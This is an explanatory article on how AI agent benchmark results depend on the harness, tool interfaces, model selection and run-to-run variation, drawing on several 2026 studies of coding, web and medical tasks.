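# Comparing AI agents across model families in the same environment

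## What is held fixed and what varies when agents are compared across models

An AI agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web or sends messages, and uses the results to choose its next action. A language model by itself only turns text into text, so every agent also needs software that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests and ends the session. That software is the *harness*, which some researchers call a scaffold. To compare models as agents, researchers usually keep one set of tasks or one simulated setting, run the agent with Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok or Qwen in turn, and attribute any difference in the results to the model.

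Companies that want to automate customer service use these comparisons to decide which model to buy. Others cite tests of whether agents lie or break rules as evidence of which developer trains its models more safely, and forecasters take rising scores as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, warns that differences in set-up and in access to the models make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. A difference in scores may still be due to the model, depending on what else changed along with it.

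### Models, configurations and trials

The *underlying model* drives the agent and is the part researchers swap, for instance replacing Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6.2 Sol. A *model family* consists of models from one developer that share a lineage, and a *tier* is a model's place in its family by size and price. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the Claude family from Haiku 5.5, which starts at $0.10 per million input tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), through Sonnet and Opus to Fable 5.2 at $8. Names don't reliably indicate tier over time. For example, Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and sits below Fable.

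The *environment* consists of what the agent acts on, such as files, websites and other agents, together with the rules and the starting state. Examples include a code repository, a mock airline's booking system and a simulated world such as Emergence World. A *trial* is one attempt at one task, a *run* is one pass over all the tasks, and a *rerun* is another run with nothing changed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a trial, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

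According to the same guide, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working together. The score also depends on the settings and the tasks, so it belongs to a *configuration*: one model in one harness with one fixed set of settings on one set of tasks. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks from their original harnesses into a common one. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated shop customers, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the published scores. In the common harness, GPT-3.5-Turbo led by 55.7% to 28.7%, a margin of 27 percentage points. The published and new runs may have differed in more than the harness, but given this reversal, GPT-4o's published lead can hardly be a property of that model alone.

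### One step of an agent

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer whom a shop charged twice. The harness begins by building the *context*, the text that the model will read: standing instructions (the system prompt), definitions of the available tools, the task, and some record of earlier steps. The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so it knows only what the harness puts there. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the model's reply at step t as

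aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ))

Here sₜ is everything the agent has accumulated so far, c is the harness's procedure for turning that into a context, and π is the model, which produces each possible reply with some probability. A researcher who swaps models intends to replace π and keep c fixed.

On the first step, every model can be given nearly the same input. The system prompt and the task stay the same word for word, but the tool definitions may not, because developers accept different formats. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, describe how OpenAI restricts the characters and length of a tool's name, while Google's Gemini interface rejects certain keywords inside a definition. Whoever writes the harness must either translate the definitions for each developer or cut them down to what every developer accepts. From the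 second step on, the record of earlier steps also differs, because it contains the model's own replies.

The harness then sends the context to the model, which in this case replies with a request to look up the customer's payments. The models are supposed to differ at this step, but the context also passes through the provider's servers, which change along with the model. OpenAI may accept a prompt that a stricter content filter at Google blocks. The model may also change without the researcher's knowledge. In October 2026 Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a script that uses the old name now tests the newer model.

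Results for models with downloadable weights can also depend on the host, because many companies host them. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some hosts cut replies short and others returned errors that the test counted as wrong answers. Hosts did noticeably worse with a recently released model than with established ones. A new model tested in the week of its launch can therefore score lower because of hosting faults.

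Next the harness parses the reply, searching it for a tool call. The parsing rules are the same for every model, but their effect varies. Some models return tool calls in a structured form through the developer's own interface, while others have to write them out as text. A misplaced comma in that text is enough to make a strict parser record a failure where a lenient one would carry out the call, so the strict rule puts only the models that make such errors at a disadvantage.

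If the call is valid, the harness carries it out and the environment changes. Zhu and colleagues, in the UniACE paper, write this as Eₜ₊₁ = δ(Eₜ, aₜ), where action aₜ takes the environment from state Eₜ to state Eₜ₊₁ under rules δ. If the environment can be reset, every model starts from the same state under the same rules, but later states differ because the models have taken different actions. The harness adds the result to its record, checks whether to retry or stop, and builds the next context. After the last step, a grader scores the trial.

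### Why the same environment is not the same treatment

Two models can start from identical files and rules and still go through quite different trials. Much of that difference should count as part of the result, because the models' own actions cause it. For example, a model that looks up the wrong customer and spends ten steps recovering fills its context with errors that the other model never has to read. A *confound* is a factor outside the model's own actions that varies along with the model and could explain the difference in results. If the question is about the model, confounds include a content filter, a host that truncates replies, and a tool definition that lost a field during conversion.

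Safety test results can reflect a model's safeguards as well as the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same specifications and price, but only Fable 5 comes with classifiers that can decline a request. If Fable 5 declined more harmful requests in a test, the classifiers could explain the difference even if the underlying model behaved the same in both. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most Claude applications, the newer Fable 5.2 sends questions that trigger its cybersecurity safeguards to the older Opus 4.8, and those that trigger its biology safeguards to Opus 5. A tester who didn't know this would mistake Opus's answers for Fable's.

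Some cases are harder to classify. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts one from an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra. A newer model scored better than an older one on an evaluation that involved querying a database. The newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause, which caps the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. The models did behave differently, and the difference did raise the score in that harness, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the newer model was that much better at the work.

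Sometimes agents are scored on different tasks under the same benchmark name. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 list scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, of 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each lab's scores come from its own set of tasks, so the 15-point gap could reflect the tasks as easily as the models.

### Three questions a comparison can ask

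Whether a difference counts as a confound depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher may want to know which model does better under the same conditions, which product does better as users receive it, or which model can do better after *elicitation*, which is work to get the best performance out of a model, such as tuning its prompts or tools.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, attempt the same 100 office tasks. The figures are the numbers of tasks completed.

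| Condition | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain harness for all three | 62 | 57 | 49 |
| Each developer's own product | 65 | 72 | 58 |
| Best harness found after a week of tuning per model | 68 | 74 | 81 |

Ash works best with a short prompt and few tools. Birch's developer sells it inside a product that has a search tool and automatically checks finished work, both of which the plain harness lacks. Cedar garbles the standard format for tool calls, and most of its failures disappear when engineers replace that format. A firm that plans to write its own simple harness should pick Ash, and an office that buys subscriptions should pick Birch. Someone who has to judge what a determined user could get a model to do, such as an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, needs to know how Cedar performs with the replacement format.

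Real gaps between these conditions are as large. Zhang and colleagues collected scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, and found six leading models of the time within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness called SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 45.9%, but it reached 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in a public harness and 72–75% in the one built by its developer, xAI. Tuning a harness also changes scores. An automated search for better harnesses raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The 55.4% is useful to someone buying Claude Code, but comparing it with a rival's SEAL score gives Claude a 9.5-point advantage that comes from the change of harness.

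Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier of capability. *When Agents Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction within one study. Its main experiment crosses several models with several harnesses on the same tasks, and it reports complete systems, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, separately as reference points.

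The ceiling is the hardest of the three to measure, because a tuned score only shows that the model can do at least that well. Another week of tuning might have taken Ash past Cedar. Tuning effort has to be equal across models, and the final score should come from tasks that nobody tuned on. Epoch AI cautions that customizing the harness for each model risks optimizing for the test itself. The starting harness also matters. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites results from Polar, a method that trains a model while it works inside an existing harness. The same model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made for it, and 22.6 points in Codex. Training goes further than tuning prompts because it changes the model itself, but the difference suggests that a model with a low score in an unfamiliar harness can still improve a lot.

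### Which models to set side by side

Comparing families also requires choosing a model to represent each one. Researchers commonly match models by release date, price or flagship status, and in late 2026 each rule selected a different set of models. Prices are in dollars per million tokens of input and output.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: 1–3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (10/50) | GPT-6 Astra (10/50) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.75/3.75) |
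| Price: 2/10 in November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Flagship: December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (8/40) | GPT-6.2 Astra (8/40) | Gemini 4 Carbon (4/20) |

Matching models by release date can mix tiers. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra followed two days later (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash was the Google model released closest to them, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, but its price was less than a tenth of theirs.

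Models matched on price can stop matching when a discount ends. Google Cloud sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until 30 November, which matched the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and that of GPT-6.2 Sol as listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. On 1 December the discount ended and Carbon cost the same as Claude Opus 5.5, one tier up, with no change to the model. Models with the same price per token can also differ in cost per task, because they can use different numbers of tokens. On one set of database tasks in the UniACE experiments, Llama-2-70B read 6.4 times as many tokens as GPT-3.5-Turbo and finished fewer of the tasks.

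Flagship status may not identify a single model from each developer. Google Cloud's *Google models* describes both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon as "Google's frontier model". Developers also choose which rival models to compare with their own. Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. When Google launched the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, it chose Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol for comparison and reported that Neon beat them on most of the listed tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026). Both selections are defensible, but neither supports a general claim about Claude and Gemini.

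The choice of which model represents a family can decide which family appears to be ahead. In Anthropic's own results on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. GPT leads by about three points if Opus represents Claude, but trails by more than four if Fable does.

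## One harness for every model, each model's own harness, or a grid of both

Once researchers have chosen the models, they have to decide which harness each one runs in. A *locked* design puts every model in the same harness. A *native* design puts each model in the harness its developer built, such as Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT. A *factorial* design runs every model in every harness and produces a grid of scores. Some researchers have found that changing the harness affects scores more than changing the model does, while others have found hardly any difference between harnesses.

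### The three designs on one set of scores

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in three harnesses they built. The minimal harness keeps the full history in the context and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarises old steps, brings back relevant ones and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks each step and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

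| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

A locked comparison reports one column, which shows which model does best in that harness. Here every column has a different winner. A researcher who ran only the full harness would correctly report that GLM-5.1 came first, but would not know that it came last in the improved harness. Some of these leads are very small. Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by half a point, which is one trial out of 200.

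A locked harness can also favour one developer's models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, and used two harnesses for Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, which controls the browser through an automation library, and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A general-purpose harness may also hold most models back. A harness written for the benchmark beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

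A native comparison takes one cell from each row. Suppose that GLM-5.1's developer sold the full harness and OpenAI sold the improved one. GLM-5.1 would win by 65.5% to 58.5%, and that result would be enough for a buyer choosing between the two products. But there is more than one way to divide the 7-point gap between model and harness. In the full harness, GLM-5.1 leads GPT-5.4 by 2 points, so the harness accounts for the other 5. In the improved harness, GLM-5.1 trails by 2 points, so the harness accounts for 9. The model's contribution is therefore +2 or −2, depending on which harness is the reference, and a native comparison doesn't include the cells needed to calculate either.

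The main results in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) mostly come from models running in their own harnesses. On the paper's 642 repaired coding tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness with a single command-line tool. The paper therefore reports results by "system", meaning a model with its harness and reasoning setting. Reading the table as a ranking of models would attribute the 2.5-point difference between the Claude and GPT systems to the models alone.

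A factorial comparison runs every model in every harness, so it can show whether a model's lead holds when the harness changes. Its main drawback is cost, because the number of runs is the number of models times harnesses times repetitions. Zhang and colleagues needed 18 runs, which cost $216 in model fees. On other benchmarks, a grid is too expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, and left it out. Some combinations of model and harness are also artificial. For instance, Claude Code can run other developers' models only through software that translates between their interfaces, so a low score there may reflect the translation.

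### Splitting the variance into model, harness and interaction

A grid also makes it possible to calculate how much of the variation in scores goes with the model and how much with the harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model m in harness h on run r as

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is the pairing's average score minus the sum of those three terms, and ε is a single run's score minus the pairing's average. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, μ is 58.1%. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above μ and the full harness averages 5.1 points above it, so without interaction GLM-5.1 should score 63.2% in the full harness. It scored 65.5%, so the interaction is +2.3 points. For Kimi K2.6 in the same harness, the interaction is −1.7 points.

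The variance of each kind of effect is the average of its squared values over the grid. It is 16.7 squared points for the harness (88% of the total), 0.6 for the model (3%) and 1.8 for the interaction (just under 10%).

Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid with a different figure. They calculate the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, which averages 18.48, and the variance of each harness's scores across models, which averages 2.37. The ratio is 7.8. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction is part of both averages:

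average variance across harnesses = harness + interaction = 16.67 + 1.81

average variance across models = model + interaction = 0.56 + 1.81

About three-quarters of the apparent variation between models is therefore interaction. This matters more for ranking models than the ratio of 7.8, because when the interaction is three times as large as the model effect, the order of the models depends mainly on the harness.

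Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks and among models of comparable ability, the harness often matters more than the model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. They reason that because the harness controls what goes into the model's context, it determines whether an agent recovers from an error or still has an important fact available fifty steps later. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but on this view it can't make up for missing feedback. The weak point is that recovery also depends partly on the model, because even a bare harness usually passes back error messages, which a capable model can use to correct its own calls.

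The experiment supports the thesis for the models and harnesses it tested, but the selection of both favoured a large harness effect. Zhang and colleagues chose the models for their nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and designed the harnesses to range from bare to fully equipped. The choice of models was legitimate because the thesis only covers comparable models, but it meant that the experiment could hardly have found a large model effect. It is also unclear whether the harnesses people use in practice differ as much as these did.

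They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, the most that a grid of this size allows. With three harnesses, a pair of models either keeps the same order throughout or has a different order in one harness than in the other two, which counts as two reversals, and there are only three pairs of models. All three pairs reversed, but two of them did so partly because of half-point leads. The two runs of each model-harness pairing never differed by more than one point, which suggests little chance variation between runs on these 100 tasks, though a different 100 tasks could still reorder models that are 2 points apart.

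### Gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found larger differences in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web, reading files and calculating. Starace ran Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three trials per question in each harness. The first harness, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it gets access to any tools.

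On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness. This 28-point difference excludes trials that failed because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. If those trials count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points. The errors occurred mainly in the two harnesses with a planning stage. Counting them as wrong lowers a harness's score because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic. Excluding them could inflate the score if the errors were more common on questions that required reading many web pages.

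The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a full web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap is still a difference between harnesses, but it doesn't show that the planner or the rater caused it.

Starace measures how sensitive a model is to the harness by subtracting its worst score from its best. This gap can never be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. If three harnesses were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 4 points, the best and worst would still differ by almost 7 points on average. An interval around such a gap will nearly always lie above zero. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on the harder questions, whose interval narrowly excludes zero, is therefore only weak evidence that the harness affects its score.

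Differences between two named harnesses don't have this problem, because they can be positive or negative. On the harder questions, with errors counted as wrong, Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher in the planner-actor-rater harness than in ReAct (95% interval 6 to 22), and Haiku 4.5 scored 11 points higher (2 to 20). The differences for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were 6 and 2 points, and both intervals included zero. Starace interprets this as a difference between model families. A regression also fitted the data much better when it let the harness's effect vary by model (p < 0.0001), with or without the failed trials, which is better evidence of interaction than the 28-point gap.

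Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Excluding failed trials, the Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The gaps between harnesses on the easier questions were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, compared with 26, 22 and 28 on the harder ones. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the choice of harness is unimportant for a stronger model.

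### Smaller gaps between finished products

Starace and Zhang and colleagues mostly tested harnesses set up for research. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested three that programmers use every day: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They ran seven models, from the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and also ran four of the models on the other 447. They reran every model, with nothing changed, in at least one harness.

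No harness was consistently best. Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses' pass rates on the hard tasks were within 1.5 points of one another, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. For individual models, the differences ranged from 14 points in one direction to 9 in the other. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 tasks in each of two runs with OpenCode, but 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set of tasks, it did about equally well in both harnesses, so OpenCode's 14-point lead did not carry over even to other tasks from the same benchmark.

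With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was the weakest harness, 8 to 9 points behind the other two on the larger set. Liu and Han found a likely cause. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with this explanation but could be chance (p = 0.08). A model that wrote shorter replies would not have reached the limit, so the problem appears as an interaction between model and harness rather than a general weakness of OpenCode.

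Two harnesses can differ even when a test detects no difference, so Liu and Han also calculated how large the differences could plausibly be. On the larger task set, 8 of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about 1 point. This is evidence against the idea that a better-equipped harness generally scores higher, since mini-SWE-agent has only one tool and never shortens the history.

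Dan and colleagues found much the same in a separate experiment, in which they ran three open-weight models on their 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a harness called Pi, with one counted trial per task. Across the harnesses, GLM-5.3's scores differed by at most 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by at most 1.7, but Inkling scored 91.6% in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. For *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero.

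The harness had a much larger effect on cost. Vats and Golev found that the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In Liu and Han's experiment, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer may therefore have good reason to care about the harness even when it doesn't affect the pass rate.

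Wang and colleagues covered a wider range of work, running five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks. They repeated every pairing three times. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and working through hospital websites. On average across these four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The harness mattered most for finding facts in long histories, where it accounted for 25% alone and 40% with the interaction.

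Much of that effect came from trials that ended without an answer. On the calculations and the patient histories, the share of trials in which a model gave an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On the questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points. A harness that lets a model run out of time lowers the model's score without making its answers worse, and a reminder to submit may be enough to fix this.

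### Whether models do best in their developers' harnesses

A native design would also be a good way to measure each model at its best if developers' own harnesses reliably got the most out of their models. Some published scores suggest that they do. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from a standard harness to Claude Code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and also found exceptionally high scores for Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. They suggest that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adapt the harness to the models, but note that their data can't show this.

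METR, which evaluates AI agents, directly tested whether two models from 2025 did better in their own developers' harnesses. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR normally uses ReAct or Triframe, a harness in which the model proposes several possible actions at each step and rates them before one is carried out. It also ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then resampled the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests that Codex did worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

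These tests may underrate the products somewhat. Claude Code and Codex are designed for a human user who checks in, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its trials by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR describes its software for connecting the two products as rough, and it did not test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex. To check whether a shortage of tokens was to blame, METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many in Claude Code, and the time horizon barely changed.

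Liu and Han's results with a newer model agree with METR's. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead of each of the other two, with a plausible range of roughly 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks in DeepSeek's own command-line harness, about as many as in the other three harnesses. Developers' harnesses are thus a reasonable choice for measuring products, but they aren't guaranteed to bring out a model's best performance. In METR's early measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which suggests that the better general-purpose harness depends on the model.

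### Why the results conflict

Wang and colleagues attribute 58% of the variance to the model and 12% to the harness, while Dan and colleagues attribute 2.7% and 0.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness's share works out to 88%. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study sampled and how the shares were calculated. The table compares the two published splits with others calculated from the studies' own figures.

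| Grid | What the calculation uses | Model | Harness | Interaction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 3 similar models | Average scores | 3% | 88% | 10% | – |
| Wang and colleagues: 5 models | Score of each run | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Dan and colleagues: 3 models | Single trials | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Dan and colleagues: same data | Without task and chance variation | 80% | 9% | 11% | – |
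| Liu and Han: 7 models, hard tasks | Average scores | 96% | 0.2% | 4% | – |
| Liu and Han: 3 similar models, hard tasks | Average scores | 32% | 1% | 67% | – |

Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding. In rows that use average scores and have no entry under "Other", the interaction includes some chance variation between runs.

Dan and colleagues' 2.7% for the model is a share of the variance in single-trial results, while Wang and colleagues' 58% is a share of the variance in scores averaged over tasks. A single trial either passes or fails, so at a pass rate of about 94%, the results have a variance of roughly 570 squared percentage points, nearly all of it due to chance and differences in task difficulty. The average scores of Dan and colleagues' three models have a variance of about 15, which is less than 3% of 570. Averaging over tasks, as Wang and colleagues did, removes the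 differences between tasks and much of the chance variation. When those are also left out of Dan and colleagues' calculation, the model's share rises to 80%. Both calculations are valid, but the single-trial share measures how well the choice of model predicts whether one attempt will succeed, and the share for averages measures how much of the difference between scores in a table is due to the model.

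The choice of models has just as strong an effect. Liu and Han's seven models averaged from 26% to 82% on the hard tasks, and with such a range almost any harness effect will look small. With the same harnesses but only the three models that averaged between 47% and 53% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview), the model's share falls from 96% to 32%. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in their data. On the patient histories, scores varied more between models than between harnesses when they included all five models, but more between harnesses when they included only three of them.

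The last row of the table also bears on the Binding Constraint Thesis, since it covers models of similar ability on hard coding tasks. The harness still accounts for only 1% of the variance. Most of the rest is interaction mixed with chance, so the scores depended on the particular pairing of model and harness, and no harness was better in general. This is weak evidence, because there were only 45 tasks and the selection was made after the results were known. But it suggests that similar models are not enough to make the harness dominate, and that one harness must also be clearly worse than another, as Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness was.

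Faulty connections between a harness and a benchmark can create such a difference by accident. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-Bench, which compared five harnesses with one model and found scores spanning 27.4 points. With the same model, one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a complete one. Much of an apparent harness effect can therefore come from the effort researchers put into installing the harness.

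Single runs inflate the gaps further. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have looked like a finding without the first run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. In general, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as a rerun did. With only one run per cell, a grid can't separate interaction between model and harness from chance variation, so chance variation will be counted as interaction.

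Gundlach and colleagues found that harnesses explained more of the variation in their data than models did, the opposite of the result in most of the larger grids. They started with a regression that predicted accuracy from cost and benchmark, then compared how much adding models or harnesses improved it. But the leaderboard used most of its harnesses on only one benchmark. As they acknowledge, this makes it hard to separate the effect of a harness from that of the benchmark, and their regression only partly solves the problem. Including cost first also understates the effect of models, because better models tend to be more expensive and cost then accounts for part of their advantage. The analysis is more informative about value for money than about whether models or harnesses affect accuracy more.

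Both sides of the dispute claim more than the evidence supports. When models differ widely in ability, the model explains most of the differences in pass rates between properly installed agents. The harness can easily determine the order of models that score within a few points of one another, and which harness helps depends on the model. The harness matters more than the model when one of the harnesses being compared lacks a basic feature, such as retries, or fails to deliver the model's answer.

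### Which design suits which purpose

A company choosing between subscriptions should test each model in its own harness, because it will be paying for the whole product. The trials should resemble the company's own work, including whether a person will be available to answer the agent's questions, and the company should report cost alongside the pass rate. It should state its conclusion in terms of the products, for example "Claude Code with Opus 5.5", without claiming to know how much the model contributed.

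A team that builds its own agent should compare models in the harness it intends to use. Gundlach and colleagues recommend the same for leaderboards meant to predict performance in use. For a public leaderboard not meant for a particular use, a simple harness such as mini-SWE-agent is a defensible choice, and it lowered accuracy only slightly in Liu and Han's tests. Readers should still treat differences of a few points on such a leaderboard as specific to that harness.

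A claim that one model is better than another in general needs a factorial design. Zhang and colleagues give two models and two harnesses as the minimum, with harnesses that differ in something likely to matter, such as how they shorten the history or respond to errors. Each pairing should run at least twice so that researchers can distinguish interaction from chance. If the same model leads by a clear margin in both harnesses, the claim has some support. If the order reverses and the reversal holds up in the reruns, each model suits a different harness. Researchers who can't run a full grid can run everything in one harness and then repeat only the closest comparisons in a second, since those are most likely to change.

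To find out how much a model can do, evaluators should try several harnesses, including the developer's own, and take the best result. The highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, which is also the problem with Starace's gaps. As with tuning, the final figure should come from a new run on fresh tasks, and every model should get the same number of attempts.

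## How tool interfaces favour some models

Two models in the same harness may not have an equal chance, because the tool interface may suit one better. The interface consists of the tool definitions, the format a model must use to request an action, the parser that reads the request, and the format of the results. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran small open-weight models in five harnesses, including their own Mingbird, on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Granite 4.2 (3.7 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (4.7 billion).

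| Harness | How the model requests an action | Granite 4.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | Structured call | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| pi | Structured call | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| goose | Structured call | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | Structured call | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell command in text | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Qwen3.5 leads in four of the harnesses but trails in mini-SWE-agent. In Wang and Huang's set-up, mini-SWE-agent runs whatever shell command the model writes in a marked block of text, and ends the trial if the model keeps replying without one. This rule ended 16 of Qwen3.5's 18 trials and none of Granite's. It also ended 15 of 18 trials for each of two smaller Qwen3.5 models. A researcher who used only mini-SWE-agent would rank Granite higher, although the result mostly reflects how well each model kept to the reply format. Granite scored zero in OpenCode because many of its trials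 ran out of time. Counting the files it had already written would have raised its score to 0.19.

### From a tool's description to its result

A harness starts by describing its tools to the model. Mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code all provide a shell, and the latter two add separate tools for reading and editing files. Liu and Han estimated that the system prompt and tool definitions take up about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Longer definitions tell a model more about how to use each tool, but they also give it more to read at every step.

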